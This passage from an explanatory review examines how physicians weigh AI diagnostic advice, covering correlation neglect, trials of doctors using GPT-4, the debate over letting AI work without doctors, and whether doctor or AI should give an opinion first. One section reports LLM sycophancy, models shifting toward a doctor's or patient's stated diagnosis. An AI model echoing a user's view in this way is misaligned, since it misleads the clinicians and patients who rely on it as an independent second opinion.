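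Another possibility is that physicians feared missing an infection and so held back after a reassuring result from an unfamiliar source. Huang and colleagues reject this explanation because it predicts a weaker response to negative results than to positive ones, and physicians responded nearly equally to both. But the experiment doesn't rule it out. Physicians who knew that the negative result was stronger evidence, but discounted it to be safe, could by coincidence have responded equally to both.

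### Counting the same evidence twice

The physicians then read three more cases, all with weak symptoms, and saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told about half the physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, in which case the dipstick added no information. They told the others that the AI had not used it, in which case the two likelihood ratios should be multiplied.

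For the physicians who had been in the AI group, two positive results should have multiplied the odds by 2 if the results overlapped and by 2.8 if they were independent. A physician starting at 20% should have moved to 33% or 41%, respectively. What the researchers had said about overlap made almost no difference. Across all the physicians, the average change in their estimates differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a difference of more than about three points.

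Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. When overlapping results were positive, physicians did count some of the evidence twice, adjusting their estimates 28% more than Bayes' rule prescribes. When overlapping results were negative, they adjusted by about the right amount. When the results were independent, they adjusted too little, whether the results were positive or negative. So they seem to have made a similar, moderate adjustment for any two matching results, whether or not the second added new information.

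More than three quarters of the physicians thought it important to see the dipstick separately, even when the AI had already used it, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

### What happened to antibiotic prescribing

In the June version of their abstract, Huang and colleagues say that these mistakes increased antibiotic prescribing. In July, Huang and colleagues added the words "in our setting". The evidence is stronger for some decisions than for others:

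- After a positive result, physicians prescribed at about the same rate whether it came from the AI or the dipstick.
- After a negative result, they prescribed in 14% of cases with the dipstick and about 18% with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).
- Among physicians who had planned to prescribe and then saw a negative result, 40% dropped the antibiotic after a dipstick. The share was 15 percentage points lower after an AI result (p = 0.037).
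- When physicians saw a positive AI result alone, they prescribed in 8.5% of the weak-symptom cases. When they also saw a positive dipstick that the AI had already used, the rate almost doubled.

The last comparison is the most direct evidence that double counting affects treatment, but it includes only 130 decisions, and the cases with two results always came later in the survey. The increase also depended on this particular tool. Its negative results were stronger evidence than its positive ones, so physicians who treated the two alike gave too little weight to negative results. With a tool whose positive results were stronger, the same habit would lead them to prescribe too little. The experiment can't show which prescriptions were mistakes, since the imaginary women had no true diagnosis.

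### Radiologists and AI that reads the same image

Overlap between the doctor's information and the AI's is a bigger problem in radiology, because both examine the same image. A shadow that misleads one may well mislead the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which professional radiologists worked with or without AI predictions, and with or without background information that the AI lacked. The background information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from AI to radiologists giving its predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own reading.

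These errors partly offset each other when the AI agrees with the radiologist, because she gives too much weight to the agreement but too little to the AI. When the AI disagrees and is right, giving it too little weight leaves her too close to her original, mistaken judgment. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct both errors, a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist using the AI. Their proposal fits the trials in which AI alone has beaten doctors who had its help. They still reported the same two errors in an August 2026 version of the paper.

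The finding that doctors underweight AI advice depends on the benchmark used. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) note in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that Agarwal and colleagues interpret the underweighting as "automation neglect", roughly the reverse of automation bias. But Kovach and colleagues also point out that Bayes' rule gives no single right answer when people don't know how an adviser's messages relate to the truth. A radiologist who seems to underweight the AI may be adjusting her judgment by the right amount for the accuracy she assumes it has.

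People may also depart from Bayes' rule in how much they revise their estimates at different levels of certainty. Kovach and colleagues asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI's opinion. Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a judgement they were nearly sure of, and less when they were undecided. Under Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength should move intermediate estimates by the most percentage points. Two other models of belief revision predicted the answers better than the modified version of Bayes' rule that Agarwal and colleagues had used. The participants were not doctors, but these results are a reason to be cautious about summarising "underweighting" with a single number.

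Radiologists also differ in how much they gain from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Those who were less accurate alone improved more with the AI, and so did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. The link with low accuracy may be partly an artefact, because radiologists who did badly without AI through bad luck would tend to do better in another round anyway. The link with confidence makes sense, since a doctor who knows how often she is wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

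### Experiments where the label made little difference

Other researchers have labelled the same advice as coming from AI or from a person, and have mostly found that the label doesn't change how doctors use it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each saw eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

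The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but the other physicians did not. The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses, though the study could have missed a moderate difference. Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong, regardless of the label. The study's design and result match those of the study on wrong advice that Sánchez describes, so readers should probably not count the two as separate evidence.

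*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report on Bioengineer.org, describes a newer randomized experiment on the kind of advice that specialists give colleagues. It reports that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from.

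Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and OpenEvidence, and rate the answers. The same physicians later rated answers by an LLM or a human without knowing the source. Median scores were similar in the two stages. The study measured only satisfaction, and Gaube's study of radiologists shows that doctors' ratings of advice can differ from how they use it.

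### What could reconcile the results

The experiment with Danish physicians compared AI with a laboratory-style dipstick test, whereas the other experiments compared it with a human adviser, so the findings are compatible. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave other people's advice less weight than their own judgement. Doctors may therefore discount advice from a colleague and an AI about equally, and trust a dipstick more than either. An experiment that gave the same result three labels (dipstick, colleague and AI) would test this.

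The experiments also measured different outcomes. Huang and colleagues recorded small shifts in probability, which can leave a decision unchanged, while Gaube and colleagues recorded final diagnoses. Even in Denmark, where the label had a large effect on estimates, its effect on final prescriptions was not statistically significant after either kind of result. Gaube's study would probably not have detected a difference of that size.

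The form of the advice may matter too. If the AI's advice is just "positive", the doctor can judge it only by its source. A written consultation gives reasons and suggestions that she can judge on their merits, and an opinion on an X-ray prompts her to look at the image again. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. When Nagendran and colleagues added reasons to an AI's recommended doses, intensive care doctors did not follow the recommendations more closely.

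Doctors also seem to hold on to their own judgement more when the problem is familiar, as a urinary infection is to a family doctor. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases and could revise them after reading an AI's recommendation. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged in ordinary clinic cases, 13.5% in emergency and general hospital cases, and 7.5% in specialist cases. Confidence explains only part of this difference, because their first plans for specialist cases followed guidelines just 30.2% of the time and so had more to correct. Internal medicine faculty who read a specialist's advice are in a similar position, since doctors usually ask for a consultation on problems outside their own field.

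Finally, the Danish physicians were using the AI tool for the first time and never learned whether it had been right. Huang and colleagues cite *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) as early evidence that radiologists who get feedback over time reject AI findings less often, though they still reject some. Some of the 41% may therefore reflect the tool's novelty. Experience could also make doctors discount a tool more if its early results disappoint them.

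## Do doctors decide better with AI than without it?

Doctors follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, so AI can make their decisions better or worse overall. To find out which, researchers can score doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. A hospital deciding whether to offer its staff a tool needs the scores for doctors with and without it. Many studies leave out the score for AI alone, which is needed to tell whether doctors using the tool do better than the tool by itself.

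### Diagnosis with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the references. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

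The physicians set out their reasoning in the format that Qazi and colleagues later used to test wrong advice. Scorers gave points for each part of an answer without knowing which group it came from.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). Sánchez points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 made no difference.

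The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone three times, and its median score was 92%. That was 16 points above the physicians without an LLM, though the interval is wide (2 to 30). The physicians with GPT-4 could therefore have gained about 16 points, but they gained about 2.

Every physician whose chat log survived had used the chatbot, so they did not simply ignore it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompts made the difference, since the physicians had no training in writing them and the researchers had refined theirs over several rounds. Some physicians may also have read the right answer and rejected it. The trial tested neither explanation. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of AI-first and doctor-first workflows, took this result as its starting point.

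The 92% also depended on the clinicians who had examined each patient, decided which findings mattered and written them up, and on the researchers who had written the prompt. The scoring probably favoured GPT-4 too, since an LLM can fill in every box at length while a physician has to type under time pressure. Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not support using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

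### Management with GPT-4

Much the same team ran a second GPT-4 trial between November 2023 and April 2024. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians an hour to manage up to five patients. They received each case in stages, as they would in a hospital, and could not change earlier answers.

One patient was a 72-year-old who developed atrial fibrillation after gallbladder surgery. Experts had agreed on 23 points for this case, covering the first tests, the decision on blood thinners, and monitoring after discharge. One sample answer earned 21 points and another earned 8.

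Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). The experts gave points for every reasonable step they could think of and set no pass mark, so scores below half do not mean that these physicians would have given their patients poor care.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. With only five cases, that comparison is imprecise, and the model's true score could be anywhere from 7 points lower than theirs to 9 points higher.

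A reviewer who did not know the groups also rated each response for potential harm:

| Rating | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium likelihood of harm | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| High likelihood of harm | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Mild or moderate harm possible | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Severe harm or death possible | 7.7% | 7.5% |

The higher scores did not come with clearly safer plans. The main score couldn't have revealed a safety problem, because it did not deduct points for wrong answers. A physician who listed five sensible steps and one dangerous one would earn the same points as a physician who listed only the five. The harm ratings are a weak check because one person made all of them.

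### Why GPT-4 seemed to help in one trial and not the other

GPT-4 may have helped equally in both trials. One found a gain of 2 points and the other a gain of 6.5, on scales with a similar spread of scores. Given the two confidence intervals, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the true effects were equal. Statistical significance in only one trial is weak evidence that GPT-4's effect differs between management and diagnosis.

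The management trial is a better test because some of its questions asked for a diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher on the diagnostic questions (3.1 to 21.0) and 6.1 points higher on the management questions. So it seems unlikely that LLMs help doctors choose treatments but don't help them diagnose.

Training in using the chatbot doesn't explain much either. Physicians in the management trial received only basic directions and technical support, and those in the diagnosis trial received no training in prompting.

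Extra time accounts for a little of the gain. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each management case, while those in the diagnosis trial were, if anything, slightly faster with it. Each extra minute on a management case was associated with 0.6 more points, and when the researchers adjusted for time, the gain fell from 6.5 points to 5.4. They suggest that consulting the chatbot may have prompted physicians to pause and think, and that a future trial could test this by telling one group to stop and reconsider without an LLM.

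The length of the answers matters more. Longer answers earned more points, and adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). This probably overcorrects, because a physician who adds heart monitoring after a reminder from GPT-4 will write a longer answer and have a better plan. But some of the extra text may have been padding that happened to match items on the experts' list, and the trial can't separate the two. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, lists scoring among the possible reasons for their contrasting results, along with the task, the information available and how physicians interacted with the model.

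### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Both trials found that physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

Effects here are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), enough that the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

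That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at one task and worse at another. Both tasks used the same design, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. They did not test this explanation, but Malone repeated it in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

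Four medical experiments with scores for all three conditions fit the pattern fairly well:

| Experiment | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants (panel score, 0 to 1) | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.667 |
| *Indirect Influences*, sepsis treatment (share of optimal plans) | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

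Only the sepsis physicians outperformed their AI, and only they did better with it than physicians or the AI did alone. However, their gain over unaided physicians could be due to chance. The antidepressant result is partly artificial because the researchers decided in advance how often the "AI" would be right.

The pattern is an average, and the 106 experiments varied enormously. Picking the better partner after seeing the results is also slightly unfair to the combination, because that partner may have scored well partly by luck. Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In the few that asked them to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the best partner, though this could be chance. A treatment plan resembles both kinds of task, because the doctor writes it in her own words but has to commit to particular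 drugs and tests.

In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision on the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues think it may work better to give the person and the AI the parts of the task each does best, but only three experiments had tried this.

Newer models score higher than GPT-4 on medical questions. If the pattern holds, stronger models should help doctors make better decisions than they would unaided, but doctors using these models should also find it harder to outperform the AI alone.

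### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In their *JAMA* essay of August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy professor, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal use this pattern to argue for changing who makes the decision. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, they reviewed studies published since January 2024 on five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They argue that a doctor's involvement lowers the AI's performance on all five. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports their forecast that AI able to outperform doctors will probably be ready to work alone on some real medical tasks by 2030.

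Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. If a doctor checked 1,000 of its decisions, one would be wrong, and the doctor could introduce a mistake by changing any of the other 999.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a system far more accurate than those in the trials. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first notes on 76 real emergency patients. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in 55% and 50%. It got about nine more patients right than the better doctor but missed about 25, though current models would probably miss fewer. If the doctors were right about some of those 25, a doctor working with the model might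 have beaten it, but we can't tell from these figures because they compare the AI only with doctors working alone.

Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in its conclusion. Southwick notes that Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and that Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. According to TecnoAndroid, Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, though this may reflect what the law requires more than what its software can do. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't make the argument wrong. The American Medical Association, which insists that physicians stay in the loop, also has an interest because it represents physicians.

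### What written cases leave out

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, which is critics' most common objection. Eric Topol wrote that the claim "remains unproven" for this reason. John Whyte, the medical association's chief executive, adds that several of the studies were not blinded and that some do not support the essay's conclusion.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when given a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he objects that patients don't usually know which facts matter. The patient in Goh's chest-pain video, for instance, thought feeling tired and breathless after a walk was unimportant. Wachter cites a 2026 Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it read the written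 version.

In a reply published in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's illness. A participant who read "worst headache of my life" might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", whereas a patient with that headache would presumably describe it properly. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't show that real patients would mention everything important without a skilled questioner.

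AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients. Expert physicians rated its interviews of actors against interviews by other physicians. Ratings for drawing out the main complaint were favourable 97% of the time for AMIE and 50% for the physicians. For medication history, the figures were 68% and 45%. So asking good questions may not remain a human advantage for long, and Wachter himself expects AI to master it eventually. But the actors had learned which symptoms they were supposed to have, while real patients may be confused, frightened or embarrassed. Doctors also learn some of what they need to know by examining patients.

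Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study of 461 real patients by Zeltzer in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, then a physician with access to those recommendations saw the patient. The physicians' final recommendations were judged worse than the AI's.

Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticizes what appears to be the same study. The patients were using a virtual urgent care service, mostly for simple respiratory or urinary complaints. The judges were not blinded, so their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, so the comparison could cover only cases where it was fairly confident, and someone else had to treat the remaining patients. The study is better evidence for letting AI handle simple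 cases and pass on difficult ones than for removing doctors altogether.

### Patients' wishes and the AI's mistakes

A more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle what to do next. Goh and colleagues give the example of a 2 cm lump found by chance in a hospital patient's lung. A doctor might order a biopsy immediately if the patient is unlikely to come back, or a scan if the patient doesn't want an invasive procedure. If the patient has little time left to live, the doctor might only repeat the imaging occasionally. An AI could ask about all of this, but a trial that scores written plans for an imaginary patient can't show whether a real patient would agree to the plan.

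Wachter compares doctors to doormen. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but expensive buildings still employ them, because they also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints. Doctors also do more than diagnose, such as breaking bad news and helping patients decide. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody, whereas US doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it isn't evidence that AI would make fewer mistakes with the same patients. Their answer also assumes that the doctor who talks to the patient must be able to overrule the AI, but a hospital could separate those jobs.

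Somebody would still have to catch the AI's mistakes. Goh and colleagues worry that physicians may become the only reliable safeguard against false information from LLMs, which could add to their mental load and make their decisions worse. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest many doctors would be a poor safeguard. A hospital could instead audit the AI's results across thousands of patients, which would reveal a recurring fault, though perhaps too late for the first patients it harmed. Doctors who review only unusual or dangerous recommendations might do better than doctors who check everything, because they would have fewer chances to overrule good advice. Emanuel himself thinks hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline.

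A trial could settle much of the dispute by randomly assigning real patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone, and following their health. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics. He told Southwick that such studies are rare because nobody has worked out who would approve an AI that treats patients alone, who would pay for it, and who would be liable for its mistakes.

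## Should the doctor or the AI give an opinion first?

A hospital that gives its doctors AI advice has to decide when to show it to them. Doctors may give too much weight to whichever judgement comes first, whether it is the AI's or their own, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

### Four possible orders

A clinic can show the doctor the AI's opinion together with the case. This AI-first order saves time, because she never has to revisit a decision she has already made, and it can draw her attention to something she would have missed. But wrong advice may affect how she reads the rest of the case, and she never learns what she would have thought without the AI's opinion.

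When the doctor goes first, she records her own answer before seeing the AI's. This protects her independent thinking and gives her something to compare the advice with. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, those who judged first were less easily misled. The paper also describes the opposite risk, that people who have committed to an answer will defend it against good advice. Going first also adds a step to the doctor's work, though patients may prefer it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations volunteered that they would prefer the physician to form an assessment before getting help from AI.

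The doctor and the AI can also assess the case independently before the doctor compares their answers. Neither opinion influences the other, so agreement between them is better evidence that they are right. This takes at least as long as having the doctor give her opinion first, and she can still defend her own view when comparing the answers.

The doctor can also consult the AI only when she wants help. That saves her attention in easy cases, but she is unlikely to ask about a mistake she hasn't noticed. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically formed their own ideas first, then asked an LLM to check or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Doctors may find it hard to avoid being persuaded, though. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted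 Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* were free to ignore ChatGPT, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores.

### A trial of AI first and doctor first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these orders. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Nearly all were in internal medicine, and just over half were still in training. The cases and scoring came from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, in which GPT-4 had barely helped doctors.

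Without retraining GPT-4, the researchers used a long set of standing instructions to have it analyse each case itself, then combine its ideas with the physician's. It produced a table listing each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's five diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. They could also ask for the combined table. In the doctor-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary references such as UpToDate, then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the AI's analysis and the combined table, they kept or revised their answers.

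| | Average score | Gain over ordinary references, in points (95% interval) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 75% | | |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | | |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the rounded median (89.5%). Neither group of physicians did better than the AI alone.

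The doctor-first group's 6.8-point gain is measured from its own initial score of 75%, so some of it may come from looking at the cases a second time. The AI-first group's gain doesn't have that problem because it is measured against different physicians' scores.

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the doctor-first group, but the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 (p = 0.22), so the trial does not establish that either order is better. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. AI first could still be moderately better, but doctor first seems unlikely to be much better.

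The difference was clearer for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. Scores on these were 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI gave its opinion first (1.1 to 16, p = 0.026), or about a third of a point out of four. However, this was one of several secondary comparisons, and the test treated every case as a separate observation although each physician contributed about four, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The next steps were also meant to investigate the illness further, so the result is weak evidence about treatment decisions.

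Physicians in the doctor-first group took 57 seconds longer per case than those in the AI-first group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. All six were in the doctor-first group, so excluding them may have made the two groups less comparable.

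Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial. The design may explain it, but their trial had no group using the ordinary chatbot for comparison. Their physicians were also more familiar with generative AI, as only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. In 10% of the doctor-first cases, the system failed to show the combined table.

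### The AI stayed close to the doctor's opinion too

The person running the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just written. The researchers then compared 29 AI responses from each group, all on the same two cases. The AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first responses (14 of 29) and 3% of the AI-first ones (1 of 29). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

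The 3% is how often the AI came up with a doctor's whole list without seeing it. Physicians in the AI-first group never recorded an unaided answer, so the researchers compared the AI's output with answers from physicians in the other group. One missing diagnosis out of three was enough to break the match, so the low figure doesn't mean that doctor and AI usually disagreed about the most likely disease. The analysis wasn't planned in advance and covered only two cases, but chance would very rarely produce a gap this large.

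This happens because an LLM produces its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text in the conversation so far. When a physician pastes in the case with her three diagnoses, they become part of the input and make the model more likely to give the same diagnoses. The researchers had told the system to finish its own analysis before considering hers, but that instruction did not remove her diagnoses from the input.

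Training can make this worse. Developers adjust many LLMs using people's ratings of the models' answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to side with the user sycophancy. *Who Does What?* gives an example from a test in which an LLM gave a second opinion on medical reports. For six reports, the model agreed with the doctor both when the prompt gave the doctor's judgement as positive and when it gave the judgement as negative.

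A second opinion is less informative if it is biased towards the first, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the difference. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that an independent AI would name the same disease in 80% of the cases where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong. If the AI agrees with her, the likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the odds to 12 to 1, so she should be about 92% sure.

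Now suppose the AI repeats her diagnosis half the time and gives an independent diagnosis the other half. It will agree with 90% of her correct diagnoses and 55% of her wrong ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, so its agreement should make her only 71% sure. She will be far too confident if she assumes the AI is independent. The AI will also contradict only 45% of her wrong diagnoses, instead of 90%.

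Newer models are still swayed by a user's opinion, at least when the user is a patient. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna in conversations where a patient pressed a mistaken belief over three turns. On average, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Doctors are right more often than patients, so following a doctor's opinion can make an AI's answer better or worse. Some of Everett's team named both effects in the title of a 2026 paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues).

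Better instructions may not be enough to keep an AI from being swayed by a user's opinion. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who arrived with a wrong self-diagnosis. Rewording the prompt gave limited protection, while separating the diagnostic reasoning from the conversation with the patient made the diagnoses more robust. A hospital could apply the same idea to doctors by sending the AI the case without the doctor's opinion, saving its answer, and then comparing the two opinions in a separate step. The AI's opinion would still not be fully independent, because the doctor who wrote up the case chose which findings to include.

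### Veterinary radiologists who went first

An older experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), shows anchoring on the doctor's side. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence scores from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers.

The final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when the AI went first and 89% when the doctor did. Both figures were pushed up because most findings were absent from most images. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists reported it 71% of the time if the AI went first and 65% if they did. The gap was 11 points for non-urgent findings but only 2 points for critical ones, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder for anything that could kill the animal.

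Doctors who gave their opinion first revised only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, though that difference could be due to chance. Going first didn't take extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Overall accuracy was almost the same (91% with the AI first, 90% with the doctor first), because seeing the AI's advice first made the radiologists more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they scored 96% with the AI first and 94% with the doctor first when the AI was right, and 62% and 66% when it was wrong. Putting the AI first therefore raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong, so it would be the more accurate order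 if the AI were right more than two thirds of the time. These small differences are too uncertain to fix the threshold, but they show why a clinic needs to know how accurate its AI is before choosing an order.

### When doctor first works better

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians talked through their diagnoses aloud. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who saw it with the case, and both groups were more accurate than physicians without AI. The doctor-first group processed the clinical information more thoroughly and was better at telling right advice from wrong. It also gained more from good advice that contradicted an initial diagnosis, the opposite of the pattern among the veterinary radiologists.

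The type of advice may explain the difference. The radiologists saw a flag and a confidence score, so they had little to consider except whether to change an answer they had already given. The physicians who thought aloud could examine the AI's reasoning. Everett's physicians also received reasons and were willing to revise their answers. In the doctor-first group, scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians who did it more careful than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

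The best order also seems to depend on how difficult the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, sometimes giving their opinion before the AI and sometimes after. Going first helped them in cases of medium difficulty but could lower their performance in hard ones, while going second risked automation bias in simple ones. The researchers attribute the result in hard cases to professional identity, because senior doctors who have just committed to an answer feel challenged when the AI contradicts them. If that is right, letting doctors record a provisional answer privately might help.

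### Orders for treatment decisions

There is less evidence on treatment decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers whether injured children in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with an AI display that summarized the patient's information and recommended a treatment than with no AI, and they took no longer. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, after many clinicians had already made an initial decision, so it often served as a check on that decision. However, the experiment didn't test whether this timing helped, because no one saw the recommendation at the start.

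Mastrianni and colleagues also review three experiments on time pressure, all with people who were not experts in the task. In one, which included choosing medications, participants under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. The other two suggest that time pressure makes people stick more to whichever answer comes first. People with less time stayed closer to a wrong AI prediction shown at the start, and were less willing to give up their own answer when the AI's came later.

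*The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making* (Miao and Wang, 2025), a registered field experiment, should provide more direct evidence. Actors with scripted conditions such as high blood pressure visit ordinary outpatient clinics and present an AI's suggestions, some good and some controversial, either before or after the doctor's initial consultation. They record the diagnosis, prescription and tests, and the main outcome is how closely the doctor's plan matches the AI's. The researchers plan 500 visits and expect to finish in December 2026. Because the advice comes from the patient, doctors may treat it differently from advice given by a hospital's own tool.

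### Urgent and unhurried decisions

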